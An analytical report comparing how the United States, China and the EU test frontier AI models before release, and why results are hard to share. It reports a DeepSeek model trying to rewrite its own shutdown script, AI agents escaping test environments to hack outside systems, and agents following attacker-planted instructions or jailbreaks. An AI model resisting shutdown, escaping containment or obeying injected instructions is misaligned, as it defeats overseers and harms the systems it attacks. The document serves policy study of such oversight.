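Chinese developers have published very little about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested other models privately. The count also covers more than five years and every kind of release, so it is better evidence of the industry's general habits than of how companies handle their few frontier models. Still, a foreign government looking for safety results on a particular Chinese model would usually have found none on the day it was released.

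DeepSeek began to change this in late November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is an outside evaluation that DeepSeek paid for. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12% with them. Those guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and do not come with the weights, so the 40% figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the model.

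About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will approve hosted services and open-weight releases separately, and will test every model it plans to open without the guardrails of its hosted service. In each risk area, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company places the model in one of three tiers:

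- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights after the applicable safety assessment.
- L2: the model equals or surpasses the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that their developers keep closed. It needs a further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3: the model equals or surpasses the best closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

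An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the open release of any model in L2 or L3. Its members come from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts only when necessary.

A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors. Whenever another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, abilities that would have put a DeepSeek model in L2 put it in L1, where the checks are lighter, although the abilities are no less dangerous. The red lines are meant to guard against this, but the extra red-line analysis starts only at L2. DeepSeek also monitors its own compliance, and 刘 notes that it is not yet known whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

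### Is the Chinese system stricter, or mainly about speech?

China's filing duty makes its pre-release regime legally stricter than the American one. A Chinese provider must complete an assessment with numerical pass marks before it serves the public, while an American developer can decline to let CAISI see its model. Carvao makes a more careful comparison, describing the American tests as similar to a tool that China already had. But on dangerous abilities, China's binding rules require less than American developers already do by agreement. A model with expert hacking skills could pass the Chinese assessment if it avoided prohibited content, whereas CAISI's voluntary tests check for those skills.

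China's compulsory tests focus more on speech than on safety, as critics say. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each of its 31 risks, 1,130 in all, and 850 of these concern discrimination or political and other prohibited content. The criticism is less true of the rest of Chinese practice. TC260, Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek all now treat hacking, biological weapons and loss of control as serious dangers, and their lists of risks would be familiar to testers in London or Washington. However, a company can ignore this newer work without breaking the law.

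China could require tests for dangerous abilities sooner than the United States, which would probably need a new law. China already has a filing system, a regulator that runs it and an industry used to assessing services before launch, so the authorities could add the tests to the existing standard. The revised standard would have to cover the release of weights as well as services, or it would miss the models that spread furthest.

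### Beijing's position

TC260's framework is a good guide to the official view. It gives development and security equal weight, but also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It favours regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes. It also says that AI must always remain under human control, and calls for work on internationally agreed principles for catastrophic risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers have warned about.

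Beijing objects to measures that it believes would hold back its development in the name of safety. The framework lists export controls as a supply-chain safety risk. In it, Beijing accuses "individual countries" of using these controls and their technological monopolies to build barriers to development. It wants common rules to come from open international bodies, including a world AI organisation that it has proposed. Chinese officials could accept an exchange of testing methods without giving up these positions. They would find it much harder to accept a threshold that delayed Chinese models while Washington continued to restrict the chips needed to build them.

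## How the European Union tests models built elsewhere

Of the three jurisdictions, only the European Union has binding rules on testing models for dangerous abilities. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and reduce the risks they find. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the officials who enforce the Act control access to the EU market but have to get the models from abroad.

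### What developers must do

The Act's testing duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level that TC260 uses for its tier of advanced systems. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European threshold is public, unlike the NSA's classified one, so developers can check their training plans against it. However, the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

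A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can hear of a model while it is still in training. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

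The developer must then evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack, and reduce the risks it finds, including those that arise during development.

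The Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. It also counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, so a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same testing duties as OpenAI. The American framework, by contrast, leaves out open models, and China's filing rules do not clearly cover them. Someone who modifies a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so people can do it without taking on those duties.

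### The Code of Practice

The details of testing are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Developers that sign can show that they meet their legal duties by following the Code, while those that don't sign have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The chapter on safety and security, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

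According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory writes a framework before releasing a model. The framework specifies what triggers an evaluation, which categories of risk it covers and how the company will reduce them. The company then has to work through the whole risk management process whenever it makes a major deployment decision. Examples from the research centre CSET include releasing a new model in the EU and significantly updating an existing one.

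The AI Office expects developers to address risks including cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Developers also have to consider how a model behaves as an agent. The European Commission points to several provisions of the chapter on autonomous abilities and the use of tools.

The signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places the model on the market. The report describes the risks the company identified, its analysis of them and what it did to reduce them. After that, according to the law firm BCLP, the company must report an incident within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took more than five days to notify Australia of the Medicare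 breach.

Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it follows the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list either. The Act binds all of these companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, but the Chinese developers have not promised to send the AI Office a report in the Code's format before a launch.

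### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with technical talks, and its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the formal powers as being for use when talks are not enough.

*Article 92*, which the European Commission publishes online, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the office can demand access to the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal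 what the evaluators did.

On paper, this is more than the British institute can insist on, but using the power takes staff. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced private testers earn their living from such contracts.

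If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the AI Act also lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request, refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

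The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. A developer might challenge this power in court because it comes from the implementing regulation, not from the Act's own articles on evaluations, requested measures and fines. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models at all and that fines are its strongest power. The legal texts contradict the first claim. His other objection, that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model over the internet, is more convincing.

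The EU does not generally require a model to pass a test before release. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission could demand to evaluate models before they are released in the region, but the Act does not make this routine. A developer tests its own model, submits its report if it has signed the Code, and may then launch without waiting for an answer. On the ladder of possible agreements, the EU has used its own law to give itself access as a foreign tester.

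### Waiting for Mythos

In the spring of 2026, European officials found they could do little about a model that its developer had not released. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, no EU body had access to it. The company declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

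At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to the model, a trip that Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported in advance. Anthropic then offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early use of Mythos. Access was not immediate because the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Part of the delay was therefore on the European side. Later in June, the American export controls took Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

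ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine noted in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* that ENISA still did not have Anthropic's newest version, Mythos 5.1.

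OpenAI looks better in this comparison, but neither case was a test before release. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra after the public did, and Anthropic's chosen partners had been using Mythos 5 since the summer. In June, Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give ENISA access. The AI Office's new powers were not involved, and ENISA does not enforce the Act.

The Commission would have had trouble compelling access in April even if its powers had already been in force. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and Mythos was not on general release. Use by a few selected partners might count as placing a model on the market, but the company could have contested that for months. The powers are weakest for models that a developer considers too dangerous to sell. The US government's unsettled position on sharing unreleased models could also complicate any use of these powers.

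The Commission can access Chinese open-weight models once they are released, but its penalties are weaker. A recall cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, and a fine deters a company less if it earns little in Europe and has no signed commitment to protect.

### The hacking incidents and the research exemption

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July gave the AI Office its first difficult case. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies. By early September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes these as the first reported use of the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for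 technology, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so by then it had not opened proceedings or found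 that either company had broken the law. If it reaches preliminary findings, the companies will have at least 21 days to answer them.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Both companies' models were being tested when they broke into outside systems, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

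The Commission has told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it will judge each incident separately. Its guidelines give this view some support, because they count a model as placed on the market when it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company.

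The exemption also does not cover testing in the real world. That helps the Commission, because the models attacked real systems. MLex reported in September that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. A developer could reply that it had planned a contained test and that an escape does not make it a real-world test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that this reading would leave a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes.

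The Commission's case looks stronger for models on the EU market than for unreleased ones. Once a model is on the market, its developer must address risks from its development as well as its use, so careless testing of that model could breach the Act. The Commission could apply the Act to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in only by treating OpenAI's internal work with it as market placement, and a court might not agree.

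Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, finds case-by-case assessment too uncertain. He wants the law updated if the exemption covers such incidents, because he thinks the danger comes with a model's "technological availability", not its launch. CFG would go further and have governments decide which systems are too risky to develop.

### Pressure from Washington and the delayed rules

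Any penalty would fall on American companies. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google 1 billion dollars in July under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that Washington might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests".

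The threat gives the Commission a reason to choose its first case carefully. A fine for refusing access or giving false information would be easier to defend than one based on a disputed reading of the research exemption. The preparations Bloomberg reported suggest that American pressure had not stopped enforcement by early December, though it could still affect the timing or size of a penalty.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers or the police use, by up to 16 months. Its stated reason was that technical standards and other support were late. A later version of the Commission's timetable puts the Act's full roll-out at August 2028, a year later than planned.

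The delay did not apply to frontier models. Their developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began on schedule a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters less as developers replace them. The Omnibus proposal would also have put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on general-purpose models. The EU has softened its AI law considerably for employers and manufacturers, but much less for frontier developers.

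### Better practice or fewer models

Supporters of the Act expect it to have influence beyond Europe. CSET judged that the Code's safety and security chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. Most leading American developers have now signed it. A company that has prepared a risk assessment for the EU has little reason to discard it when launching the same model in Japan or Brazil. Governments without a testing agency can also copy the Code because, unlike the American framework, it is public.

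Events in 2026 weaken this argument but do not refute it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the Code, and their models still broke into other organisations' systems. But the AI Office could not yet impose fines when most of those incidents happened, so they are better evidence of how well the Code works as a promise than of how well the Act works as enforceable law. The first proceedings will be a better test of the Act.

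Industry critics reply that the Act slows innovation and makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. They warn that developers will launch late in Europe or not at all. Meta gave a partial precedent in July 2024, when it said it would keep its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, out of the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, not the AI Act.

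In the Mythos affair, Anthropic held the model back everywhere, and the order to cut off foreigners came from Washington, so the affair does not show that the AI Act drives models away. No frontier developer appears to have publicly withheld a model from Europe because of the Act's testing duties. Such decisions can be hard to detect, however, because a company can delay a European launch without giving a reason.

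Developers would have more reason to keep models out of Europe if the AI Office regularly demanded weights or blocked launches. A developer that withheld a model would largely escape the office's powers, while European companies and agencies would lose a tool they might need to find flaws in their own networks. The Commission makes that outcome less likely by relying on technical talks and letting developers launch without prior approval. But this approach also leaves European officials dependent mostly on what developers tell them about a model before its release.

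## Why one government cannot simply use another's test results

European officials would depend less on developers if they could use the results of a government that had already tested the same model. American testers often receive a model before its release, and the US government could in principle share their results with the EU's AI Office. Accepting those results in place of the office's own would be mutual recognition, which is hard to arrange even between friendly governments because their testers do not measure the same things.

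### The three systems compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer agrees to take part; a classified threshold for hacking ability defines covered models | A provider offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | The model matches the most advanced ones, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Risks tested | Hacking for covered models; CAISI can also test for biological and other dangers | 31 risks, mostly prohibited content, discrimination and violations of rights | Cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents |
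| Tester | CAISI and other agencies; the NSA director designates covered models | The provider, whose work regulators can check | The developer; the AI Office can also test |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model; CAISI also tests after release | Before the service opens, and again after important changes | Before the model reaches the market, and at later major decisions |
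| Publicity | Framework unpublished and hacking benchmark classified; CAISI publishes some results | Pass marks public; companies rarely publish results | Rules public; the developer's report goes to the AI Office |
| Consequence of failure | None in the published rules, but the government has used export controls | The provider must correct the model and retest it; regulators can suspend a service | A request to reduce the risk, then possible restriction, recall or fine |

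The EU and CAISI look for similar dangers, so an American finding on biological weapons would at least be relevant to the AI Office. A Chinese filing would not, because it mainly concerns content. On political content, the Chinese and American criteria conflict. The Chinese standard counts harm to the national image as a fault, while CAISI counts agreement with the Communist Party's talking points as one. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, which agreed with about 26% of those points in Chinese and 7% in English.

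Two testers can also get different results from the same test. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

A test's result can depend on how much computing the tester allows. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stopped at 3 million tokens would have accurately reported that no model could finish it. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

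CAISI's own results include smaller examples. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. When it tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that the company recommends. In July it scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and a joint report with the British institute two weeks later gave 24%. If two governments had agreed to treat a score of 22% or higher as dangerous, only the second result would have put the model in that category.

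### What each authority would know about one model

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model is unusually good at hacking. The developer plans to sell it in the United States and Europe, but not in China.

CAISI would test a version of the model with reduced safeguards and might find that it can take over a simulated company network. The NSA would use its classified benchmark to decide whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. CAISI could publish its own findings or give them to an ally, but the NSA's score would stay secret. The government would tell the developer as much of the assessment as it considered appropriate. No published rule covers whether the developer may repeat what it was told to a European official.

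The developer would have notified the AI Office that the model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would also have given the office a report on its own tests and on the safeguards in the version for sale. Officials could compare this report with anything CAISI published. But if the two disagreed, officials would have trouble telling whether the difference came from the safeguards, the tasks or each tester's effort. The AI Act requires the office to protect trade secrets in such documents, so it could probably give other governments a general conclusion but not the report itself.

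The Cyberspace Administration of China would have nothing at first, because the developer does not offer a service to the Chinese public. The model's outputs would still reach China. Some people would use the model through foreign accounts, and a Chinese company might train its own model on the outputs to copy the original's abilities, a practice called distillation. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, notes that White House science policy director Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

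The Chinese regulator would receive its first file, containing pass rates for content and refusals, when the company registered a chatbot based on the copy. Beijing could share these rates without revealing much, but they would not help Washington or Brussels judge the danger. Washington would hold the finding that Beijing would most need: that the original model can break into networks. If the Chinese company then published the copy's weights, CAISI could download and test them too.

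### Are the powers converging?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank led by Sundeep Waslekar, is more hopeful. GCSP presented the group's argument in July 2026, just before the launch of its report, *The Essential Convergence*. The group believes that very different governments now fear the same four things: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also sees growing agreement that someone should test models for these dangers before release.

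The group would apply the extra scrutiny to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP whose abilities go well beyond the previous state of the art. It defends this range by noting that several governments have independently arrived at thresholds near the lower figure. Its examples are TC260, South Korea and the drafters of a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, who want a comparable threshold. Waslekar would limit any international rules to the four dangers, which might make the rules acceptable to governments that reject wider regulation. Governments could keep some tests classified while scientists standardised others for open use.

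The agreement about dangers is real. The EU's list is nearly the same, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has red lines for all four. But official tests cover fewer dangers than officials worry about. The NSA's threshold concerns only hacking, which China's compulsory assessment does not explicitly cover. CAISI has been renamed, and its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include manipulation or loss of control.

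The agreement on testing before release is also more limited than it appears. According to GCSP, the shared instinct is that "someone" should test a model before it ships. A regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign result needs to know who ran the test, and the tester is different in each of the three systems.

The compute threshold is the most outdated part of the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The group would require a model to meet both a compute and a capability criterion before it received extra scrutiny, so those models would have escaped it however capable they were. The group wants governments to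 review the compute range as algorithms improve, but each time they lowered it, they would also bring in more models that were no longer remarkable. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP handles the problem better, particularly because the Commission can also designate models below it.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A foreign government therefore cannot reliably tell from published information whether a model is above the threshold. Governments could avoid both problems by basing the threshold only on ability, but they would then need a common test, and the American test for hacking is classified.

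### What a shared test can give away

Even if governments agreed on a test, a state might lose something by running it with a rival or explaining how it works. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety can backfire:

- It can advance the frontier for everyone, because some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable.
- It can help a rival more than oneself, which is a particular concern for the country in the lead.
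- It can expose sensitive information about other technology. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It can create openings for harm. One partner might hide a backdoor in a jointly built system, or misuse computers that the other has shared.

Given these risks, the researchers find that rivals would have more difficulty cooperating on shared infrastructure and evaluations than on verification and common protocols, although they do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas. The difference comes largely from how much new knowledge the work produces. People writing a protocol mostly codify what everyone already knows, and a verification method can be designed to confirm only what a state has already declared. Testers, however, try to discover things about a model that even its developer may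 not know.

Bucknall and colleagues do not expect evaluations to do much to advance the frontier directly, though developers may work harder on an ability once a difficult test for it exists. They see more danger in sharing elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's full ability. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built the same instruction into some products. A tester who shares such a technique may therefore help a rival improve its model. A numerical test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

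The risk also depends on the form of cooperation. Two governments can write a set of test questions together at little risk, but a joint test may require each side to give the other privileged access to its models and testing systems, which a hostile partner could compromise.

Hacking and biology tests are the hardest to share because several of these dangers apply at once. A realistic hacking test contains methods of attack, and possibly unrepaired flaws. If the testers modelled it on a real power grid or military network, it also shows where that system is weak. The writers of a good biology test have to know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and a rival could learn those steps from the questions. The testers could release a score and keep the questions secret, but then the other government would have to trust the score without being able to check it.

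Hacking tests are more open in practice than this reasoning suggests. ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tester gives the model a vulnerable version of V8 and its patch, then measures how powerful an attack the model can build. Because the flaws have already been patched, sharing the test reveals little. A Chinese laboratory could run it on a Chinese model and compare the result with CAISI's. Biology has fewer such tests. CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private and uses them to measure how often and in how much detail a model answers, not whether the answers are correct.

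Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That might work between many pairs of countries, but it would be a poor start for the United States and China, which disagree about what counts as false or biased. Some of the paper's other suggestions look more promising, such as joint research on detecting whether a model saw the test questions in training, or on evaluating the monitoring systems meant to catch a model misbehaving. After the break-ins of 2026, every government with frontier developers has a reason to want better monitoring.

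Some of the testing infrastructure is already public. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect, a tool from the British institute. Chinese testers can use Inspect without any agreement between governments, and according to the paper, sharing high-level tools of this kind exposes little. Early experiments also suggest that one party can run a test in a secure environment without seeing the other's test data. This might eventually let an agency run secret questions on a foreign model, but both sides would still have to trust that the environment was secure.

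### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Governments would need to share less detail if they trusted one another's testers. The best evidence on this comes from CAISI's published tests of Chinese models. CAISI can test these models without asking anyone in China because their weights are usually open.

CAISI's methods are careful. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. DeepSeek had no access to two of the nine, so the model could not have trained on their questions. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it had set the model up correctly.

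To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, then placed the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

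CAISI concluded from the same analysis that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. DeepSeek V4 got 90% on graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 got 71%. CAISI gives the five areas equal weight, so competition mathematics counts as much as hacking. That is a reasonable way to rank competitors, but a regulator could not use the eight-month figure to decide whether the model was dangerous.

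CAISI's later tests come closer to answering that question. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

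In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.AI uses in its hosted service, and warned that testing the hosted service might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but Z.AI could reasonably object if a government used it to judge the hosted service.

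The fastest test was of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July with its weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so two foreign governments had published results before the weights were due. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

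The joint report lists its limits. The testers could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders. The two agencies still completed the joint test in about a week, but they belong to allied governments. The Chinese government did not take part and, as far as is known, neither did the developer.

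Private companies have begun to test Chinese models in a similar way. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular, the company that ran the test, had not seen a stronger result from an openly available model. Irregular's tests were also involved in the break-ins at American developers, and a Chinese official would probably raise this before accepting its findings.

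### Safety testing or competition

American officials have given Beijing good reasons to suspect CAISI's motives. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that this evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" made clear "that American AI dominates". As well as security, CAISI measured the models' cost, their downloads and how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Its mandate also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

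The timing of the results has also depended on politicians. In the Just Security article, a former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. A foreign government has less reason to rely on a tester whose superiors choose when to publish, even if the tests are sound.

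Yet some of the findings concern safety problems that would matter to users in any country. In the September tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Even the political tests may matter for security, because the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

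CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its testers tried 31 publicly known attacks against GLM-5.2 and failed to hijack it. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to report either result.

The tests therefore serve both purposes, but a foreign regulator can partly separate the two. The results on hacking, hijacking and safeguards are specific enough to be useful as warnings. The figures on cost, downloads and how many months Chinese models are behind the frontier mainly help Washington follow the race. CAISI could ease some of the suspicion by publishing the weaknesses of American models in the same detail. Its recent published assessments focus on Chinese models and use American ones mostly for comparison.

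Beijing's public complaints are general, and it does not appear to have answered CAISI's findings test by test. When American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology" and of stigmatising Chinese companies. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), President Xi Jinping warned in July against any country stretching the concept of national security to put its own interests first.

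Chinese officials also have a practical reason not to help. The Just Security article proposes using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models in the American market, and argues that joint assessments with allies would make such restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". It also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a good American standard. That prediction is too sweeping, given how well GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. But if the proposal reflects thinking in Washington, a Chinese developer that cooperated with CAISI could be supplying evidence for a ban on its own product.

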